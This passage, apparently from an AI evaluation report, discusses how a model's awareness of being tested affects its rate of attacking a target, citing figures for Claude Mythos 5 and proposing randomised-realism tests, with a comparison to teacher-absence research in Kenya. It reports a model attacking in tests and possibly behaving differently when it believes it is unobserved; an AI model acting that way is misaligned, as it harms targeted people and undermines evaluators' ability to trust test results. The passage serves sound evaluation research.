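In both cases, the attack rate on the test falls from 42% to 18%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, its attack rate there would be close to 50% in one case and 18% in the other.

A model's remark that it is being tested is often correct and gives evaluators useful information. It isn't evidence of bad intentions. Recognising a test doesn't always lead to better behaviour, because a model that thinks the situation is artificial may attack more readily, believing that nobody can get hurt. The Institute told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and the attack rate did not fall. Unless the model disbelieved this, the result counts against the idea that it attacked only because it thought the target was imaginary.

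Evaluators could vary the realism of the same task at random and see whether the attack rate changes. This would be more informative than comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Those runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how realistic they are.

Glewwe and colleagues had a similar problem in Kenyan schools. Teachers who saw an observer arrive could walk from the staff room to their classroom, so the researchers gave more weight to whether teachers were at school at all, which was harder to change on the spot. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is probably a record of what they do in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.
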